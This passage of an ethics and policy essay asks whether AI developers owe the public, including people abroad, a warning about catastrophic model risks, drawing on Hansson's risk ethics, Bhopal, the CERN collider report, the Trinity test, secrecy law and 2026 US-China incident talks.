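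The first rule allows a risk whenever the total benefit is greater than the risk. Hansson rejected it because it lets one person bear the danger for someone else's gain, as when a polluting factory makes Sweden richer but harms the health of people in neighbouring countries. A stricter rule would require each risk to benefit every person exposed to it. That would stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for the people it endangers. Hansson therefore looked at whole systems of risk-taking, in which people accept the risks from each other's cars and factories and all benefit. He noticed that such a system could still give one class of workers all the dangerous jobs and leave them barely better off than they would be outside society. His final rule requires an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" means the person at risk.

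The family in Nairobi could complain that it runs about the same risk of an epidemic as the family in Ohio, with a smaller share of the profits and a weaker health service, even though it may well gain something from AI, such as cheap medical advice. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggested sorting people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. Here the company decides and benefits, while the family mostly bears the risk.

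The main objection to Hansson's rule is that it gives no way to measure what is equitable. Any developer can claim that its work will benefit the whole world. Hansson called the rule preliminary, and his entry *Risk* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007, revised 2022) still describes a credible criterion for overriding the right as yet to be found. A cut-off at some low probability looks arbitrary. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a tradition that counts stealing a penny as a violation of rights sets no minimum size for a harm, so it is unclear why it should set a minimum probability.

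This is a serious problem for deciding whether the company may run the model, but a smaller one for deciding whether it must tell people. The family can't argue for a fairer share of the benefits, or for better protection, if it has never heard of the risk. Hansson also held that in such cases the right is overridden but doesn't disappear. A person whose right is overridden is usually still owed something. For example, a surgeon who postpones one patient's operation to treat an emergency has done nothing wrong, but she owes the first patient an explanation.

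### Why people can have a right to know without a right to refuse

Doctors have to inform patients and get their permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, requiring permission gives a single non-expert a veto. One could argue that AI companies need the same permission from everyone they endanger.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) began with that intuition. A taxi driver asks a family whether he should try to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström remarked that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

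But Häggström did not think individual consent could work on this scale. If everyone had a veto, one refusal would stop any project that affects many people, and the technological progress behind much of the world's wealth would end. If a majority could decide for everyone, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Following Hansson, Häggström doubted that this would count as informed consent.

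Häggström still held that companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large". Such consent would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue, and voters who understand it, and he thought the world had neither. He didn't specify whose elections he meant. If only Americans voted, the family in Nairobi would again have no say, an outcome that supporters of the all-affected principle would reject.

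His paper depends on the contested judgement that the risk of human extinction from AI is already well above 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller won't accept his conclusion that the leading companies are acting impermissibly. But they can accept his point about information, because even a majority can't meaningfully agree to a risk it doesn't know about.

The reason for not giving everyone a veto is that one person's refusal would overrule everyone who wanted to go ahead. Warnings don't have this problem, because telling a family in Nairobi takes nothing from a family in Ohio. Similarly, a quarry has to sound a siren before each blast, even though it doesn't need every neighbour's permission. Neighbours who hear the siren can bring their children indoors, and they can complain to the council if the blasts come too often.

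Informing people could give them a veto in practice, as a company might object, because a frightened public could force it to stop. But a company that can go ahead only as long as people don't know what it is doing can hardly claim a justification that those people could accept.

People also disagree about how much risk is worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that someone would accept for the benefits of AI, and gave his own as 2 per cent. Häggström calculated that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, though he was wary of relying on such calculations. He also warned against applying the limit to each model separately. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after thirty-five releases. A developer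 that keeps its risk estimate private applies its own limit to everyone, including people who would have chosen a much lower one.

### The United Nations' standard for companies

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, contain a version of this duty that does not depend on a theory of risk. They apply to all companies, wherever they are based. Principle 21 covers communication.

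Under its general rule, companies should be prepared to explain publicly how they address their effects on human rights, particularly when affected people, or others on their behalf, raise concerns. Under a stricter rule, companies whose operations pose "risks of severe human rights impacts" should report formally on how they address them, without waiting for a complaint. That matters in the pathogen case because people in Nairobi can't raise concerns about a model they have never heard of.

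Principle 21 sets three conditions for companies' communications. They should be accessible to their intended audience, in a form and at a frequency that reflect the company's impact. They should give enough information to judge whether the company's response to the particular impact is adequate. And they should not endanger the affected people or the company's staff, or compromise "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality".

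A mass-casualty epidemic would threaten the right to life of everyone exposed, so the company could hardly deny that the risk is severe. A sentence in its annual report about taking biosecurity seriously would fail the second condition, because nobody could judge the company's safeguards from it. The third condition would keep the steps for making the pathogen out of the report. It might also protect details of how the company trained the model, but the existence of the danger hardly seems a legitimate commercial secret.

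Principle 21 still falls well short of a duty to warn each exposed person. It sets no deadline, and it concerns how a company addresses a risk, so a company could describe its safeguards at length while saying little about how likely they are to fail. The United Nations stated that nothing in the principles creates new obligations in international law, so a Kenyan could not sue under Principle 21.

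Under Principle 23, a company facing conflicting requirements should obey the law but look for ways to honour human rights. A company whose home government tells it to keep quiet might, for example, disclose that a danger exists and how large it is if the government has classified only the technical findings.

### What people in Bhopal were not told

Shortly after midnight on 3 December 1984, about forty tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticide, began escaping from a factory in the Indian city of Bhopal. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths. Estimates that include later deaths run to 15,000 or more, and hundreds of thousands of people were injured. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of Union Carbide India Limited, which owned the factory.

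Union Carbide, the American parent company, knew that such a leak was possible. In May 1982 its engineers inspected the Bhopal plant and reported that toxic material could escape from the methyl isocyanate unit and storage area. The company later said that its subsidiary had dealt with most of their concerns. In September 1984 an internal survey of the sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, found that a runaway reaction could occur in the methyl isocyanate tanks there. The company did not send that warning to Bhopal, where a runaway reaction caused the disaster less than three months later.

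The Indian subsidiary had the inspection report. It also knew that a leak of another gas, phosgene, had killed one of its workers in December 1981, and in 1984 its own managers shut down the refrigeration that kept the tanks cool. State officials knew about the worker's death. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been predicting a disaster in print since 1982, but the state's labour minister told the legislature that the factory posed no danger to the city.

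Most people in the crowded settlements beside the factory wall knew that the factory made something for crops, but nobody had told them what was in the tanks or what to do if it escaped. When the gas came, many ran downwind, which kept them inside the cloud and made them breathe harder. Methyl isocyanate reacts with water, so a wet cloth over the nose and mouth would have given some protection. People could also have moved across the wind, or stayed inside if they had a solid house. This advice would have fitted on a leaflet, though it might not have been enough for people in the flimsy huts closest to the factory, and nobody can say how many lives it would have saved.

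Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate in Institute, West Virginia, so Americans wondered what was stored near their own homes. In August 1985 a different chemical leaked from the plant there and sent more than a hundred people to hospital. The following year Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It required companies to tell state and local planners which hazardous chemicals they held, report dangerous leaks immediately, and file yearly figures on toxic releases for a public database. Companies could withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret, but not from a doctor who needed it to treat someone.

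Thousands of Indians had died, but the resulting American law protected only people living near factories in the United States, not those living near American companies' factories abroad. India passed its own rule in 1987, requiring hazardous factories to disclose their dangers to the public nearby. Leaving each country to regulate its own plants works reasonably well for chemicals, because the people most at risk live near the plant and their own legislature can regulate it. But an AI model in California could endanger people in Nairobi even if its developer has no office in Kenya.

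Bhopal is strong evidence that officials can know about a danger for years without the people exposed to it being told. It is a less exact guide to what a warning about AI would achieve, because Bhopal's residents faced a known chemical in a known place and could have been given specific advice. In the pathogen case, nobody has made the pathogen yet, so the company could tell Kenyans that the danger exists but not how to protect themselves. The case for warning the public directly is therefore stronger when a thief has copied the model than when it is only on the company's servers.

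### CERN's safety report on the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, set a more encouraging precedent. Before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, some people feared that the collisions would create microscopic black holes or an exotic form of matter that could destroy the Earth. In June 2008 CERN published *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report by five physicists, along with a summary for people without scientific training.

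The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth for billions of years at energies as high as the collider's or higher without destroying it. Critics had pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the planet, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to get trapped. The physicists answered that very dense stars would have trapped even the fast black holes, and those stars have survived.

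CERN had twenty member states at the time, all European, but it did not limit the report to their governments or citizens. Anyone in Kenya with an internet connection could read the whole argument. The Manhattan Project's physicists, by contrast, had examined in secret whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere.

However, CERN had assessed its own experiment, and four of the five physicists worked there. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council endorsed the report, but particle physicists outside CERN had also waited years for the collider's results. The legal scholar Eric Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that a court asked to stop the experiment should consider such interests when deciding how far to trust the experts.

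Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that their argument contains a mistake may be much larger than the probability they calculated. Hansson had made a similar point about the public's distrust of experts. For someone who can't check the calculation, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk, and it is not irrational to worry about it.

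Developers that test their own models have the same conflict of interest as CERN, with much more money at stake. But these critics could examine CERN's reasoning because CERN had published it. A confidential briefing for the Swiss and French governments would have had the same weaknesses, and few people could have pointed them out.

CERN's example is a limited precedent because its report explained why people were safe, and nothing in it would have helped anyone build a black hole. The company in the pathogen case would have to publish bad news about its own product. CERN's example therefore shows that an organisation can easily address a safety assessment to the whole world, but not that a company will do so when the findings are embarrassing.

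### Whether the duty is too demanding, and the harm of false alarms

The argument only requires a company to take reasonable steps to make a warning available to everyone exposed, not to reach billions of people separately, which would be impossible. A frontier developer could publish a few clear pages and have them translated into Swahili and fifty other languages at trivial expense. Most people would never read them, but journalists, doctors and opposition politicians might, and they could tell others.

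A better version of the objection is that everyone imposes small risks on everyone else. Häggström suggested that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. Nobody should have to issue a warning before crossing a street, so the first premise is limited to serious risks. That limit will be somewhat arbitrary, for the reason Nozick gave, but lawmakers often draw arbitrary lines, and California has drawn one at fifty victims. Help with most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen is clearly a serious risk, wherever the line is drawn.

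The objection that warnings cause alarm has more evidence. In September 2008 a father in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh said that his teenage daughter had killed herself after television reports that CERN's experiment might end the world. CERN's own report was reassuring, but a developer's warning would reach people through the same kind of television channels. People can also learn to ignore warnings when the disasters they describe repeatedly fail to happen.

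Union Carbide's subsidiary acted on this worry in 1982, when it separated the siren that warned the city of Bhopal from the one that warned its workers, to avoid alarming the neighbours over minor leaks. On the night of the disaster, staff sounded the public siren briefly, then turned it off while gas was still escaping. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who spent decades studying how people behave in disasters, found that real panic is rare. The crowds that fled in Bhopal were reacting sensibly to a gas that nobody had explained to them.

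Scientists normally take more care to avoid announcing an effect that isn't there than to avoid missing one that is. A company deciding whether to warn people of a risk may have reason to do the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is better to delay a flight and find that the engine was fine than to take off with a faulty one. A false warning about AI could do more harm than a delayed flight, so a single odd test result wouldn't be enough to justify one. But the company in the pathogen case was sure enough to brief Washington and strengthen its security. It could tell everyone else that the model can help make a dangerous pathogen, that as far as it knows nobody outside the company has a copy, and what it is doing to keep it that way.

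## The view that security and rivalry justify silence abroad

Such an announcement could alarm a security official in Washington, because terrorists would learn which company to hack and a rival government would learn what American models can do. The official might agree that the family in Nairobi has a claim to hear about the danger but still want the company to keep quiet, because speaking could raise everyone's risk of an epidemic, including the family's.

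People who defend silence on these grounds tend to treat three arguments as one: that details help attackers, that a public warning also reaches rival states, and that the law may forbid the company to speak. These arguments need separate answers because each applies to a different part of what the company knows.

### Details that would help an attacker

Hardly anyone disputes this argument when it is applied to operational details. If the company published its staff's questions to the model along with the answers, it would give away part of a weapons protocol. Publishing a software flaw is also dangerous, but only until the flaw is repaired, so someone who finds one normally tells the software's maker and waits for the repair before publishing. Kenyans who use the software benefit from the delay as much as Americans do, as long as the repair reaches them.

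Anthropic followed a version of this practice in late 2026, when it found that a powerful model could potentially attack lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a report for the news site The Record, says the company showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings affecting the security of some encryption now in use, without naming the systems. They said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat", and the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

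The agencies withheld the operational detail but told the world that a danger existed and roughly how serious it was. The developers evidently did not object. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies joined officials in repeating the assessment a day later.

International lawyers had drawn much the same line in 2001. Under article 14 of the articles on transboundary harm, a state of origin may withhold information that is "vital" to its national security, as well as industrial secrets and intellectual property. It must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. In its commentary, the International Law Commission called this a narrow exception and said that even then a state should provide, for example, a general description of the risk and the type and extent of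 the harm. So the United States could refuse to show Kenya the model's answers about the pathogen, but it should not hide that a model in California could help someone start an epidemic.

The exception applies to what a state owes the public under article 13 as well as to what it owes other governments. Its weakness is that the state of origin decides what is vital, and the Commission relied on that state to decide in good faith. An official can call a test result vital because it is embarrassing, and Kenya would have trouble proving otherwise.

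### A warning that also reaches rival states

American officials treat the rivalry argument as settled policy. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump wrote of enhancing "our global AI dominance" and protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. By September, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), his administration was threatening sanctions and accusing Chinese companies of "distilling" leading American models, or training new models on their answers.

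Semafor's *View* on the government's secret testing rules made the case more openly. It argued that the real use of early testing was to give the US government a head start on what is coming. That could be valuable for attack and defence in cyberspace, "something you'd want to keep private anyway".

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives the argument a more exact form by modelling several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its care, so a winner with a care level of 0.3 has a 70 per cent chance of causing one.

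Suppose two teams each have a skill level drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster. If neither knows anyone's skill, including its own, each does best by choosing a care level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. If both know everything, the more skilled team can set its care level no higher than its lead in skill, since any more care would let the other team overtake it. That lead averages one third, so disaster follows two-thirds of the time.

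That is a real argument for secrecy, and it doesn't depend on theft. But the harmful knowledge in the model is how far ahead each team is, and every team already knows how dangerous carelessness is. The result therefore supports keeping quiet about a lead, but has much less bearing on warning the other side about a danger it may have underestimated. Disaster also becomes less likely in the model as the teams mind each other's victory less.

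If the company in the pathogen case published general risk information, a Chinese developer would learn to test its own models for the same ability, which would be good for people in Ohio, but would learn nothing about how to train such a model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, predicts that governments will classify some of their tests for such dangers while scientists standardise others for open international use. If that is right, engineered epidemics are among the few subjects on which American officials should want Beijing to be well informed.

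Hacking is a harder case, because the same ability that endangers Kenya is useful to the NSA. If a model can break into power grids, an official might want to keep that quiet so that foreign grids stay vulnerable. This reason has nothing to do with protecting people abroad from attackers, and it would be hard to justify to a family whose hospital depends on such a grid.

### When the bare fact is useful to a rival

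Sometimes the valuable secret is that something can be done. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his colleagues had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. General information about the risk, without any instructions, had been enough to start them looking.

States can react in the same way, since a government will spend more on a problem once it knows that someone has solved it. This may explain what the NSA reportedly did before its December announcement. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, an article for a German news site, summarised accounts in the New York Times and the Financial Times that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, with any further work to be done by a small team working closely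 with the NSA. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. If the accounts are accurate, officials were worried enough to ask for a pause but still announced that the discoveries existed, presumably because they thought that getting people to change their encryption was worth giving foreign codebreakers a hint.

Silence can also give information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

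The bare fact helps a rival most when it is surprising and the rival can act on it quickly. In the pathogen case it may not be very surprising, since developers have discussed this danger publicly for years. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had stopped several apparent efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A Chinese laboratory would learn little from hearing that one more American model could help with such research.

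If the model had instead found a cheap route to a pathogen that no expert had considered, the company could be vaguer and announce only that one of its models had passed its threshold for biological danger and that nobody outside the company had a copy. A vague warning is less useful. When the December announcement came out, for instance, it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice research or something else. But a Kenyan who heard the company's vague warning could still ask her government what it knew. Complete silence is justified only if even that warning would prompt a rival to search for the route, and only while the rival doesn't already know it.

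### The Trinity test

Physicists faced this problem during the Second World War. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this impossible. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. In 1959 Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that the physicists would have stopped if the chance had been greater than about three in a million, though Bethe maintained that there had never been any such chance.

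The army exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled being annoyed when Enrico Fermi offered bets the evening before on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The main surviving report on the question, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, is dated August 1946. They concluded that the air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental data.

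The physicists could hardly have published even a general warning. If they had announced that an experiment in New Mexico might ignite the atmosphere, German and Japanese scientists would have known what kind of experiment it was. This seems a strong defence of their silence in 1942, when the United States was at war, its scientists believed that Germany might get a bomb first, and a warning would have revealed what the enemy needed to know.

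By July 1945 the defence of secrecy was weaker. Germany had surrendered in May, and Japan was nowhere near a bomb. The rival that mattered was the Soviet Union, and in June Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given its agents a description of the bomb's design. Secrecy hid the risk from almost everyone who would have borne it, but not from the Soviet Union. After Hiroshima in August the bomb's existence was public, and the government could have published the physicists' reasoning about the atmosphere, yet the 1946 report stayed classified for many years.

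Trinity is also a poor precedent for disclosing a risk only to one's fellow citizens. People living near the test site got no warning, and the army told newspapers afterwards that an ammunition dump had blown up. Even the vice-president, Harry Truman, received no proper briefing on the bomb until he became president in April 1945. The American public knew no more than foreigners did, so nobody could have claimed that it had examined the risk on the world's behalf.

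### What a government can classify

A company might accept all this but reply that the law leaves it no choice. Anthropic gave a limited version of this reply in its May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, had been testing the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic did not publish the results, and the agency gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance.

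Secrecy law can be a reasonable excuse for silence, but it covers few cases. Most American secrecy law concerns the government's own information. Under a 2009 executive order, officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. If a company's biologists test the company's model at the company's expense, their finding meets none of these conditions. Officials who hear about the finding at a briefing can classify their own notes, but the company's knowledge remains unclassified.

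Joint testing is different because a government that supplies classified questions or methods can control the results, and company staff with security clearances can go to prison for revealing them. A developer that wants to stay free to speak therefore has reason to run and record its own tests before joint testing begins.

Two unusual laws restrict information that private people produce. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, no matter who worked it out. Lawyers call such data "born secret". In principle the act could cover text about bomb design that a model wrote and no official had seen. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if she used only her own money. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and face prosecution. But nobody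 would apply to patent the discovery that a model is dangerous.

The government tested the Atomic Energy Act in 1979 by trying to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, blocked publication, partly because he thought that wrongly allowing it could help cause a nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The article came out that November, and no higher court decided whether the ban had been constitutional.

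The *Progressive* case is a weak precedent for silencing the company in the opening case. Morland's article gave operational detail about how a weapon worked, and the government relied on a statute specific to nuclear weapons. American courts are very reluctant to ban publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to do so even for the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

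No published American rule now restricts information about biology or hacking the way the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an export-control order led to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in the summer of 2026. But those controls generally exempt information that a company makes public, and a statement that a danger exists hardly counts as technology.

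### The executive order on testing before release

If there is a new duty of silence, it most likely comes from the June 2026 order. In it, Trump directed the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified way to measure AI models' hacking abilities. A model above a classified threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

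This access is subject to conditions that include "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements". The wording doesn't settle whom these bind. They most naturally read as stopping officials from leaking or misusing a company's model, since the same list includes protection for intellectual property. They might also bind the company, particularly where officials share their classified assessments with it. Either way, the White House order concerns only cyber abilities, so it wouldn't cover the pathogen finding. It also bars using that section to create any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model, and it doesn't ban developers from publishing their own findings.

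The framework that the agencies drew up with developers may contain the details, but the administration has kept it secret. CBS News noted that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal that they took part. Sam Altman did reveal that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, so he evidently didn't have to hide the company's participation.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some developers may therefore have signed promises of silence that nobody outside has read. A company that signed voluntarily would have a worse excuse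 for silence than one under a court order, because it could have asked for an exception for general warnings.

Most critics of the secrecy do not want the tests themselves made public. De Mooy pointed out that export rules have for decades included published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected instead that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposed having independent research centres with security clearances check the work. That would make the assessments more reliable, but it would not tell the public, in the United States or abroad, anything more about the danger.

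### What a company can do under an order

Suppose the government finds a lawful way to silence the company. Under Principle 23 of the United Nations' Guiding Principles, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when the law conflicts with them, and should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as a legal liability. In its commentary, the UN added that a company in this position should respect human rights as far as the circumstances allow and be able to show that it tried. A company that obeys the order and does nothing more does not meet that standard.

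Until the government orders it not to, a developer can publish the general finding, and nothing obliges it to brief Washington first and wait for permission. An official could fairly accuse the developer of racing to evade the law if it published operational detail or knew that a lawful ban was coming, but not if it was keeping an earlier promise to publish every finding of a certain severity within, say, 30 days.

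A company bound by a secrecy order can contest it in court. In 2016 Microsoft sued the US government over orders, often with no end date, that forbade it to tell customers about searches of their data. The Justice Department tightened its rules on such orders the following year, and Microsoft dropped the case. A developer could ask permission to publish only two or three sentences with no technical content. Judges and officials would find this harder to refuse than a request to publish everything.

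The company can also disclose that an order exists, if the order allows it. Since 2014 American technology companies have been able to report roughly how many secret national security demands they receive, in broad bands such as 0 to 249. People in Kenya would learn very little from a statement that the American government had forbidden a developer to describe one serious risk, but the Kenyan government could ask Washington about it. The statement might also help give Kenya the reasonable grounds it needs to request notification under article 11 of the 2001 articles.

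If an order forbids even that, the company may have said all it can. But it can still decide whether to keep running the model, because an order not to disclose a danger doesn't require the company to keep creating it.

### When the developer is Chinese

The rivalry argument could also be used to justify keeping Americans uninformed. A developer in Hangzhou might discover that its unreleased model can help with most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. If it briefed the Chinese government, officials might tell it to say nothing abroad because the Americans would exploit the information. A family in Ohio would then know as little about the danger as a family in Nairobi would if an American developer stayed silent.

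China already restricts what companies may tell foreigners about software flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and they may not disclose unpublished flaws to anyone abroad except the product's maker. That November, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a huge number of computer systems worldwide. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program, and the foundation fixed it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company hadn't told it promptly. People everywhere were safer because a Chinese company had warned an American organisation before its own government.

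The argument that the law forbids disclosure is probably stronger for a Chinese developer than for an American one. Chinese secrecy law is broad, officials can interpret it as they please, and a company that sued them over an order would be very unlikely to win. Publishing before an order arrives is also more dangerous in China, since officials might decide afterwards that the information was already secret. A Chinese company may therefore deserve more sympathy for staying silent, but its silence still leaves a family in Ohio uninformed about the risk.

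A defender of secrecy can accept the symmetry. Poker players wrong nobody by hiding their cards, because everyone at the table has agreed to play, and perhaps great powers may hide their discoveries from each other in the same way. But the family in Ohio never agreed to play, and Kenya is not even one of the rivals, so the comparison excuses at most some secrecy between the two governments. To justify withholding warnings from Kenyans, the defender has to argue that any warning they received would reach Beijing. That is true of operational detail shared with a ministry that leaks, but it matters much less when the warning contains only general information about the risk.

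### The US-China incident channel since September 2026

The United States and China have begun to accept that some warnings should pass between them. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic and changed the subject to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Attitudes changed in spring 2026, when the strong hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

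On 20 September, before President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the proposal after talks in New York, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian news report *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, though the two governments agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for incidents.

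Little has visibly come of it since. In November, Bessent said the countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, and that he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of 17 November, with another round of talks due that month, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

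The US or Chinese government has to learn about an AI incident before it can warn the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Other experts quoted there suggested that the channel cover deliberate attacks using AI and accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

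The finding in the pathogen case would probably fall outside such a channel, because nothing has happened yet. If someone stole a copy of the model, the US government might tell the Chinese government within hours, but neither has promised to tell the Kenyan government.

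## Whether having no vote in the developer's country makes silence a wrong

The three views differ on whether it matters that people abroad have no vote in the developer's country, whether home governments pass warnings on, and who could receive a warning in a country with no AI safety institute. The first is a question of principle, since someone could accept briefing Washington as a substitute for warning people in Ohio but not for warning people in Nairobi.

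### A voter in Ohio and a nurse in Nairobi

Suppose the company in the pathogen case has briefed only the US government. A voter in Ohio and a nurse in Nairobi run the same risk of dying in an epidemic, and neither has heard of the model. But the voter has some protection that the nurse lacks. The officials who know about the danger work for a president she can vote against, and her senators can question them in a closed hearing. If it comes out that they ignored the warning, she can help remove them.

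The difference is easy to exaggerate. The voter can't punish officials for ignoring a warning she has never heard of, and hers is one of more than 150 million votes. She is protected because politicians fear voters as a group and know that secrets tend to come out. The nurse isn't entirely powerless, because anyone in the world can request American government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies can withhold classified ones. Kenya's health ministry has less access than the nurse, because American intelligence agencies can't release records to foreign governments under the act.

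Ohio and Nairobi also differ in ways unrelated to voting, such as the quality of their hospitals. A cleaner comparison is between the nurse and an American aid worker who lives next door to her and votes by post. If lacking a vote creates a distinct wrong, the company's silence wrongs the nurse in a way that it doesn't wrong her neighbour.

Both women need a warning for the same reasons, such as keeping masks at home, but the company can offer the aid worker a defense of its silence that it can't offer the nurse. It can tell the aid worker that people she can vote out know about the danger and are dealing with it on her behalf. Democracies keep many secrets from their citizens on roughly this basis. In the United States, for example, small committees of Congress see intelligence that the public can't. The company can't give the nurse this answer, because she has no vote in its country.

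On this account, the company has the same duty to warn both women, but the aid worker's vote gives it a partial excuse for not warning her. The nurse's lack of a vote makes the company's silence harder to excuse but doesn't create a second wrong.

### Where the expected deaths would fall

In Häggström's case, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. About 340 million people live in the United States, so if everyone is equally exposed, about 340 of those expected deaths are there and 7,660 are in other countries. American officials therefore answer to voters in a country that bears about 4 per cent of the risk.

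The nurse and the voter are in equal danger, since each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but a government that counted only its own people would overlook most of the expected deaths. When American agencies assess safety rules, they typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, preventing the 340 deaths expected in the United States is worth $3.4 billion, and preventing all 8,000 expected worldwide is worth $80 billion. If a safeguard cost $20 billion and removed the risk entirely, an official who counted only people in the United States would reject it, while one who counted everyone would buy it.

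The split holds only if exposure is equal. If an epidemic killed 1 per cent of people in the United States and 2 per cent of people elsewhere, because hospitals elsewhere were weaker, the foreign share of deaths would rise from about 96 to about 98 per cent.

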